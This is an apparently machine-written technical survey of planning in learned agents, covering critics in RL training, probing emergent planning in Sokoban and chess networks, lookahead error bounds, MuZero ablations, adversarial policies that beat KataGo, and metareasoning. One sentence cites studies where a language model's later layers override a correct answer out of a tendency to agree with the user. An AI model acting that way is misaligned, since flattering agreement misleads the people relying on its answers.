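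The comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model, not GLM-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model solved 23.0% before training with either method, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where the model could run Python code, GRPO reached 93.5% and SAO 97.3%. In both comparisons, GRPO had the same protection against outdated data as SAO. Without it, GRPO training collapsed after about 160 steps. Replacing SAO's critic with a running average of recent rewards on each task lowered the AIME score to 79.8%. Updating all of the critic's layers gave 90.6%, so a poorly trained critic can do worse than GRPO, which has no critic.

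*Li²SAO* (2026) supports that conclusion. It compares GRPO with a lighter version of SAO that skips the critic's initial training. GRPO did better on reasoning problems answered in a single turn, while the lighter SAO did better on agent tasks with many turns. On those tasks, the lighter SAO lagged well behind early on because its critic had not yet learned much. The proposed fix is to start with group comparison and switch to the critic once it has had time to learn.

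A critic that is accurate enough for training may not be accurate enough to choose actions. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested a PPO critic on household tasks described in text and on a simulated shopping site. The critic got worse at identifying the better of two actions as the end of the task got further away, and was close to chance for the most distant decisions. Training can tolerate some of this error because it combines the critic's estimates with actual results. With the value of $\lambda$ that Hou and colleagues used, the actual result gets about half the weight at the start of an attempt and more towards the end. A planner that uses a critic before acting does not yet have a result to combine with the critic's estimate.

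Critics for long tasks may improve if they get more data where their estimates are least certain. *FOCUS* (2026) chooses the points in an attempt where further samples should reduce the critic's error most, then has the agent continue several times from each. With the same generation budget per training step, the method beat GRPO on legal reasoning, deep search and locating relevant code. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult information-seeking, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.4%, 7.2 points above the strongest alternative. The method branches only during training, where the environment can be reset, and the critic and policy retain what they learn from the branches.

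## Planning inside a single trained network

In the search agents described so far, an engineer wrote the planner, even where training supplied the evaluator and the world model. Some networks have no hand-written planner but still behave as if they plan. They avoid moves that look good now but cause trouble much later, and they perform better with more computing time. Training may have produced a planner inside the network, or the network may have stored good responses to many patterns. Researchers cannot tell which from behaviour alone, because a large enough collection of stored responses could produce any given move.

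### What would count as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Testing this means looking for four things inside the network:

- a representation of actions beyond the next one
- a representation of what those actions would lead to, such as where a box would end up
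- a comparison, so that a bad prospect makes the network drop one plan for another
- a causal effect, so that changing the represented plan changes what the agent does.

Researchers look for the representations with probes, small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe can mislead by computing the answer itself from the raw input. A checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) therefore requires probes to beat a suitable baseline by a wide margin and to predict consequences several steps ahead, not just the next action. Even then, the network may hold the information without using it, so the causal test matters.

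### A Sokoban agent with no planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner loses the level. Bush and colleagues used a type of network that Guez and colleagues had introduced in 2019, and it played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learned from rewards alone, without a world model or a search procedure, and solved 97.3% of new levels.

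For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as another option. The simplest probes each used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but did far better than probes that used the board itself. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Probes for "the action in three steps' time" and similar quantities did only slightly better than their baseline, so the network seems to store a map of routes rather than a list of moves.

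To test whether the agent used this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when they changed its own path, and 80.6% when they changed a box's path. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

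Extra computing time also improved the plans. When the agent had to stand still for five moves, the network ran 15 more times before acting. The routes the probes read out predicted the agent's later moves steadily better, and the agent solved more of the difficult levels. The increase in solved levels is stronger evidence that the plans improved, because a bad plan can also predict behaviour accurately.

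The evidence that the network compares plans is weaker. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way through. Within a few runs, it had switched to a longer route that worked. Such examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they come from specially designed levels and don't identify the score that made it switch. The network has a value output, but this served as a critic during training, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest policy output.

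### The score is part of the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another network of the same type to look for the missing mechanism. Its memory has 96 grids, or channels, and they found that 59 hold planned routes. A typical one is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

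The network builds routes from both ends. Some weights start a route at each box and each target, and others extend it one square at a time in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few squares, so that another branch can grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. If two routes for the same box survive, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

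Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activity in these channels resembles an action value, because it rises along routes that reach a target, falls along routes that fail, and determines which route the network chooses. But it does not match the value implied by the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step and so should make longer routes score lower. To test this, they gave the network two unfinished routes from the same box to the same target, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The activity does not account for route length, and the network usually takes short routes in ordinary play because they connect first.

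This network therefore comes close to meeting all four tests, but it has no separate evaluator. A single number on a square both records a step of the plan and measures the support for it. The same structures appeared in four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Other designs may work differently, since this network's memory is shaped like the board, which makes it easy to store a plan as a map. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without this kind of memory, but it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

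### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, in which a network guides a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. The network makes one pass through its 15 layers and outputs a probability for every move. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, assuming that lookahead is most likely in these positions.

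Researchers first ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied its activity for one square into a run on the original board. The square where the third move would land (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. One component in a later layer carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in this component to zero often did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

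This is evidence of lookahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that matter to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and fainter traces of the seventh. The components involved depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether the opponent recaptures on the square where the first piece landed. This fits a set of specialised mechanisms better than one general search routine.

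Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. In one position White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the checkmating move's low probability to features that overrated the need to defend around one of White's pawns. The parallel pathways show that the network considers several moves, but it could still choose between them by adding up clues for each move, without comparing predicted outcomes.

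### When the network finds the move and plays another

Lookahead inside a network does not always control the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela's network would have played after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

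Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. They altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training objective did not cause the problem, since the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits when run on these puzzles.

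The network also has a value output, which in 97.0% of the lost puzzles was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. The policy output does not use that comparison, because making it requires running the network again on each new position, which a one-step lookahead outside the network can do.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Leela network solved 88.6% of the same general set of puzzles when it played its policy's top move, 95.9% when it chose by value, and 99.6% with 400 simulations of tree search.

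### Chess from predicted search results

The main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess using only stored evaluations. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish's search to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion action values. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values, then had it play the move with the highest predicted value.

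The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It had not memorised them, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. Against other programs, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the values. The gap between the network's two ratings may come partly from differences between the two groups of opponents and partly from occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do.

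Some failures follow from playing by value alone. In a winning position, checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five both have a value of 100%, so the network may switch between them and never finish either. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%. The network's input is also only the current board, so its values can't account for a position being about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. They added a check for repetition, but it covers only the next move.

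The experiment shows that strong play and accurate values are weak evidence of planning, but it does not show that this network lacks lookahead. Networks with the same number of parameters generally played better with more layers, up to about 16, as one would expect if the layers carry out successive steps of a calculation. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the layers to see whether they do.

### Reasoning in one stream of text

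A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. One network does both the planning and the evaluation, generating approaches and criticising them in the same text.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, explain such text with what they call Meta Chain-of-Thought. They start by noting that published solutions leave out how people found them. A problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points, has a proof of a few sentences, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved it. The proof opens by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and readers can't easily see why until they know the rest. A model trained on such proofs learns what a solution looks like but not how to search for one.

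In their notation, $q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the steps of the written solution, $a$ is the answer, and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the thoughts that came before it:

$$p(a, s_1,\dots,s_n \mid q) \propto \int p(a, s_1,\dots,s_n \mid z_1,\dots,z_K, q)\, \prod_{t=1}^{K} p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, q)\; dz$$

The product gives the probability of generating the thoughts one after another, and the other factor gives the probability of writing the solution once they are complete. The integral sums over all the trains of thought that could have led to that solution. Ordinary chain-of-thought training covers only the steps in the written solution. Xiang and colleagues propose training models on the thoughts as well, including the dead ends, and argue that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 already carry out this kind of search within their text. They cite as evidence that o1's lead over most other models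 grows with the difficulty of the problem, and that models outside the o1 series write solutions about as long as human ones.

Researchers have also trained models directly on search. The 2026 survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate the steps of a classical search algorithm on Sokoban and then to solve puzzles in fewer steps. Another model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to reflect and explore alternatives, first from examples of the format and then by reinforcement learning.

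The word "search" needs care here. Better results from longer text are only behavioural evidence, as the Sokoban agent's gains from standing still were before anyone probed it. A sentence such as "this approach fails" may reflect a real assessment, or it may be a phrase that often precedes a change of direction in the training text. A tree search also records its options and can return to an earlier state exactly as it was. In a chain of reasoning, a failed attempt stays in the text and can influence everything after it, and nothing ensures that the model will reconsider an option it dropped early.

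These objections weaken the claim that the model runs a search algorithm more than the claim that it plans. The Sokoban network also keeps no such record, yet it forms routes and abandons bad ones. The causal test would be to change a criticism in the text and see whether the model then keeps the approach it would have dropped. The text is easy to edit, but the model may also have judged the approach internally before writing the criticism.

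A value signal inside a language model would be an internal quantity that tracks the chance of success and affects what the model writes next. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer was readable in a language model's intermediate layers, but later layers overrode it because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. These findings don't demonstrate a value signal, because an answer is not an estimate of how well a line of reasoning is going.

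### What engineers lose when the parts are fused

An engineer can print the value of every leaf in AlphaZero's search. To interpret the Sokoban network, which is tiny by the standards of a language model, Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect all 96 channels by hand. They found no clear pattern in 21 of them, and they cannot yet explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another.

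Replacing a part is harder still. Boige and colleagues made an AlphaZero-style program stronger by replacing its leaf values without changing its search. This was possible because the search receives each leaf's value as a single number. The Sokoban network has no such interface between values and search, so making it prefer short routes for their own sake would mean changing how it builds routes.

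Adjusting one function also tends to disturb another. The Sokoban network was trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), and on much larger boards its planned routes fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend these routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, instead of only up to 15 by 15. Larger factors could leave it unable to backtrack from a wrong route, because the weights that extend a route also carry the signal that erases it.

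Developers of reasoning models face the same difficulty. Training a model to criticise its own work better also changes the weights it uses to propose that work. Developers can add a separate verifier and test or replace it, but it can judge only what the model writes, after the model's own criticism has already shaped which approaches it pursued.

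## How far lookahead corrects a wrong value estimate

With lookahead, the value estimate only has to cover rewards after the last predicted step, and discounting reduces the effect of its errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error at a leaf 50 steps ahead is reduced to 61% of its size at the current decision. However, the predicted steps can add their own errors.

### Three sources of loss

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a limit on how much these errors can cost. Like TD-MPC2, their agent scores an $H$-step plan by its predicted rewards plus a final value. Its expected return $J$ falls short of the best possible return $J^*$ by at most

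$$J^* - J \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\, C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v \right]$$

The value error $\epsilon_v$ is the largest gap, in any state, between the evaluator's estimate and the value under the best policy. The search error $\epsilon_p$ measures how far the chosen plan falls short of the best available plan, judged by the agent's own predictions. $C$ contains the effect of the model error $\epsilon_m$, which is the most probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states after any action:

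$$C = \epsilon_m\left[\, R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max} \right]$$

$R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value estimate. After $t$ predicted steps, up to $t\,\epsilon_m$ of the probability may be on the wrong states, so the expected reward for that step can be wrong by $t\,\epsilon_m R_{\max}$. The last term applies the same reasoning to the leaf. (Model error is narrower here than in Yin and colleagues' work, where it included mistakes in the scoring rule.)

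If the model and the search are both perfect, only the value error remains, multiplied by $2\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplier is 198 for one step of lookahead, about 19 for ten steps and about 3 for fifty. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100. If the evaluator is also never wrong by more than 0.1, the agent can lose at most 19.8 with one step of lookahead, 1.9 with ten and 0.3 with fifty.

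### Replanning weakens the guarantee

To keep the proof simple, Sikchi and colleagues assume that the agent carries out all $H$ actions before it plans again. However, tree search and model predictive control usually replan after every action or every few actions.

Replanning at every step makes the guarantee much weaker. Each time the agent relies on a misjudged leaf, it can lose up to $2\gamma^H\epsilon_v$ in value. An agent that carries out whole plans risks this loss once every $H$ steps, while one that replans risks it at every step, because each new plan ends at a new leaf whose value may also be wrong.

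A bound for the replanning agent follows from two known results. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) describes such an agent as choosing each action by looking one step ahead, using values already improved by $H-1$ steps of lookahead. Discounting limits the error in those improved values to $\gamma^{H-1}\epsilon_v$. An older theorem that Sikchi and colleagues cite limits the loss from a one-step choice to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in the values. Multiplying the two bounds limits the replanning agent's loss to $2\gamma^H\epsilon_v/(1-\gamma)$.

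| Steps of lookahead | Multiplier if the agent carries out whole plans | Multiplier if it replans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 |
| 50 | 3 | 121 |

For an agent that replans, fifty steps of lookahead therefore reduce the worst-case loss by 39%, not 98%. Engineers still have reason to use replanning, because it limits the damage from an imperfect model and the worst case occurs only if the evaluator misleads the agent at every decision.

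### When the model is wrong

Even a small model error can cancel the gain from lookahead. With rewards of up to 1 and values of up to 100, the model-error term in Sikchi and colleagues' bound is $19{,}800\,\epsilon_m$ at every horizon. If the model puts 0.1% of the probability on the wrong states at each step ($\epsilon_m = 0.001$), this term adds 19.8 to the bound on the loss. Extending lookahead from one step to fifty reduces the value-error term from 19.8 to 0.3, but the total bound is then 20.1, slightly worse than the 19.8 for a single step with a correct model.

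Model error adds so much to the bound because one wrongly predicted transition can distort the estimated value of everything that follows, which may be worth 100. A 0.1% error can therefore shift the estimate by about 0.1 per step, which adds up to about 10 over the roughly 100 steps that carry weight under a discount factor of 0.99. The bound doubles this because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the plan it rejects.

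*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives a similar bound, with the same value term but a model term that grows with the horizon. The best horizon then depends on which error is larger, and engineers usually don't know the size of either. The paper's agent therefore averages the estimates from all horizons up to $H$, and shifts weight towards the shorter ones as its value estimate improves. In simulated robot tasks with a deliberately inaccurate model, it performed about as well as a planner with the true model.

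### When deeper search chooses worse

These bounds rely on discounting, which board games usually don't have. A win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 20, so an error at a leaf can reach the root at full size. Around 1980, Dana Nau showed that in some games deeper minimax search makes the choice of move less reliable, even though the program knows the rules perfectly, an effect known as search pathology.

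A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose every position has two moves, and 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to move, the share that stays constant at every depth. Neighboring positions are won or lost independently of each other. The evaluator labels each position as won or lost, and 10% of its labels are wrong at every depth. The program must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and it picks at random if they look the same.

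| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 82% |

When the program searches two moves ahead, it scores the positions after each of the opponent's two replies. A winning move leads to two won positions, and minimax rejects the move if the evaluator mislabels either of them, which happens 19% of the time. A losing move looks like a win only 7% of the time, but the average of the two error rates is 13%, up from 10% without the extra step. Each further level of search repeats this with less reliable inputs.

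Most real games don't meet these conditions. Evaluators tend to become more accurate as the end approaches. In the example, if only 5% of the labels were wrong four moves ahead, the program would choose correctly 90% of the time, which is just enough to break even. Neighbouring positions also tend to have similar results. If every position that followed a move had the same true result as the move itself, searching three moves ahead would raise the program's accuracy to 97%, because several labels would have to be wrong together to change the result of the search. Some lines of play also end within the search, which replaces an estimate with a certain result.

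### What search contributed to MuZero

Bounds and toy games describe extremes, but *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what search does in a working agent. The researchers switched off parts of MuZero's search on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and simulated robot control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full agent got 100.

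| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Calculating training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the networks better targets and better experience to learn from. After training, search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, but it added little on most other tasks. Efroni and colleagues also proved a benefit during learning when the agent has an exact model. If it stores the results of $h$-step lookahead as its new values, it needs about $1/h$ as many episodes to learn.

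Search depth mattered less than expected, as agents trained with a search only two steps deep did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Giving trained agents a much larger search budget than usual, 625 simulations per move, lowered the median score by 4.7 points. The learned model was only part of the problem, because replacing it with an exact simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

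Another experiment by Hamrick and colleagues separates value errors from model errors. They replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy prior and takes the one with the highest value. Performance fell sharply, even when the agent planned with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations of this search amount to one step of lookahead with a perfect model, yet the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is less accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. The bound depends on the largest value error in any state, and breadth-first search takes the agent to states where the errors are large.

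MuZero's world model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predicted returns with the real ones for agents trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The errors grew with the number of predicted steps, even for the agent's own policy. They were also larger for sequences of actions the agent was less likely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training predicted very inaccurate returns for the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model may be unable to recognise a better policy when it finds one.

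He and colleagues then tested planning with the model alone, scoring leaves with random rollouts in the model instead of the value network. Without the policy prior, the search worked to some extent on Cart Pole, a control task, and failed completely on the other two tasks. With the prior, it improved on the policy in both control tasks, though much less than a search with the true model did, and gave no improvement in Breakout. Besides saving time, the prior therefore keeps the search close to the actions for which the model is accurate, which makes the search safer but limits how far it can improve on the policy.

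### Two games from 2026

More recent work on games with hidden information has found similar results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) describes an agent for a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin's agent uses a network trained to imitate the runner-up. Each turn, it generates plans for the whole turn and samples possible sets of hidden cards for the opponent. It then predicts one turn of replies for each set and averages the value network's scores.

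The agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with both sides using the same deck. The same network without search won 26.8%, so search added almost 25 percentage points. Looking further ahead did not improve play, and neither did sampling more than about 32 sets of hidden cards. Play did improve when the agent considered more plans for the current turn, and when it had better information about the opponent's deck. In separate tests, the agent won 50.5% of games when it treated all available cards as equally likely, 56.6% when it guessed from the runner-up's typical choices, and 59.6% when it knew the exact deck. The deck is part of what the world model has to predict, so the agent gained more from a better model than from deeper search.

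Pokémon battles show more directly where search corrects the evaluator. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for the official format, in which both players choose their moves at the same time and a single pair of choices can have hundreds of random outcomes. Most of the agent's strength comes from search. A shallow search with a simple hand-written score won 71% of its games against the policy networks playing alone.

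An early version of the value network overestimated the result by an average of 0.28 in the first two turns, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but by only 0.01 after the seventh turn. Yu tested how well search corrects value estimates on 33 positions near the end of a game, where exact calculation could put firm limits on the true value. The worst network's direct estimates fell outside these limits 79% of the time. After search, every network's estimates fell within them.

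Late in the game, search can correct the value network because it can reach the actual end of the game. In the opening, search stops many turns before the end and takes its leaf values from the same optimistic network. Neither deeper search nor further training removed this early optimism. In games against people, search reduced the mean squared error of the agent's forecasts from 0.214 to 0.171. Always forecasting 50% would give an error of 0.25. Even after search, the error was 0.22 in the first three turns, compared with 0.10 from the eighth turn on.

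Quadrupling Yu's search budget alone gave a win rate of only 50.8% against the standard agent. Also considering more of the agent's own moves and calculating more precisely at each position raised this to 63.7%. Against people, there was no clear difference between a version with even more search, which won 60.0% of its matches, and the standard agent, which won 58.7%. The internal gain may not have carried over because both sides in those tests used the same value network, so the agent with deeper search could win without correcting the errors they shared.

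### A blind spot that search shares

Yu also retrained the network's value output only on actual game results, but it still overrated lost positions. Yu concludes that self-play had not covered enough such positions. These gaps matter most when an opponent can steer the game into the positions that self-play missed.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and follows AlphaZero's design. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

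The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 95.7% of games against it. That version had a patch against an earlier trick that made KataGo pass too soon. Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, where a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

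More search helps, but slowly, because the same network that misjudges the ring also scores the leaves, so averaging the leaf scores doesn't cancel the error. The search finds the danger only if it reaches the capture, and by the time the capture is close enough to find, it may be too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

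### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced in December 2022, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with these rings. For the second, they alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the weakness came from KataGo's reliance on local patterns.

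The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were trained on, but new adversaries beat all three defended programs. The table's result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
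| Same program | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained version of the original | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Extra search was effective against one adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, with changes in shape that a human player would find trivial. The networks had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits but became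 less effective with more search.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions. Finding new attacks takes far more computation than defending against known ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well current versions would hold up.

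In Rubin's card game, search also gave partial protection. An attacker trained specifically against ByteRL eventually won about 90% of its games. Attackers trained the same way against Rubin's searching agent won 62% when the agent sampled 16 sets of hidden cards and 69% when it sampled 64. That difference may be chance, because Rubin trained only one attacker per version. Beside these figures, Rubin lists win rates against ByteRL of 50.5% and 56.6%. Both come from games with 64 samples and differ only in what the agent assumed about the opponent's deck, so they don't show that more sampling makes the agent stronger.

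An opponent that knew the strategy and hidden information of Yu's agent won only 49.6% of games against it, which seems a better result still. But the opponent chose its replies using the agent's own estimates of what each would achieve, so the test shows whether the agent mixes its moves unpredictably enough and can't reveal positions that the value network misjudges. The KataGo adversary found such positions because it learned from the actual results of its games.

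## Deciding when to plan

Extra search gives KataGo some protection against the ring attack, but it takes much more time. Few agents can plan that much at every step, and an agent that never plans loses the benefits of looking ahead. Many agents therefore need a rule, or *gate*, for deciding whether to act on the fast estimate or plan first. A gate is applied before the planner has produced anything, unlike a rule for choosing between two finished answers.

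### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard approach in the late 1980s. They treated each piece of thinking as an action with its own benefit and cost. The notation here follows *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). $U(a)$ is the utility of an action, $b$ is what the agent believes now, and $b'$ is what it will believe after a computation $c$. The *value of computation* is

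$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

To value a computation, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be after the computation than it is now, then subtracts a penalty for the time or energy used. It runs the computation with the highest value, and when no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. If the agent's beliefs are sound, thinking is as likely to lower its estimate of an action's value as to raise it, so thinking helps only when it changes the agent's choice.

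Suppose the courier robot estimates that it has a 0.6 chance of success if it takes the corridor. If it takes the courtyard, its chance is 0.7 when the loading ramp is open, which is three days in five, and 0.2 when the ramp is shut, for an average of 0.5. Without planning, the robot takes the corridor. If it first works out whether the ramp is open, it takes the courtyard on the open days and the corridor on the others, so its average chance of success is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.66$. Planning therefore adds 0.06 to its chance of success, and the robot should plan if the delay lowers that chance by less than 0.06.

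Uncertainty is a reason to plan only when planning could change the agent's choice. Suppose the corridor is now worth 0.75. The robot is as unsure about the courtyard as before, but the courtyard is worth only 0.7 even if the ramp is open. The robot will choose the corridor whatever it learns from planning, so planning has no benefit and any delay is a loss.

Game programs can use the same test to skip parts of the tree. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value could change which move looks best. Russell's Othello program expanded a position only when the expected benefit outweighed the computation required. It beat a six-move alpha-beta search by six games to two using the same evaluator, and examined about 76,000 positions compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games is a small sample, and the position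 counts exclude the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine.

The time an agent spends deciding when to plan can matter a great deal. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent that reasons perfectly about its own reasoning may do worse than one that doesn't do so at all, because it can use more computation to reach the same decision. An approximation that takes little computation may do better than both.

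The most common approximation assumes that the agent will run at most one more computation before it acts. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that this assumption fails in general, although Russell and Wefald's Othello program used it successfully. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains that it tends to make an agent stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence.

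For example, suppose the corridor works 70% of the time and the robot knows nothing about the courtyard, so it considers every success rate equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulated trips, its estimate for the courtyard is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. One success would raise the estimate to 0.67, which is still below 0.7, so a robot that considers only one simulation would not run it. Two successes in a row, which have a probability of one third, would raise it to 0.75. The option of simulating twice therefore increases the robot's expected success rate by about 0.017, and the robot should start if simulations take little enough computation.

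Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best stopping rule, the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the first courier example, perfect information is worth 0.06, so if the penalty is 0.02, the robot should run no more than three computations on average. The usual rules for choosing simulations in tree search don't determine when to stop, because they come from the theory of slot machines, where each trial costs money and the player can go on forever. An engineer therefore has to set the number of simulations separately.

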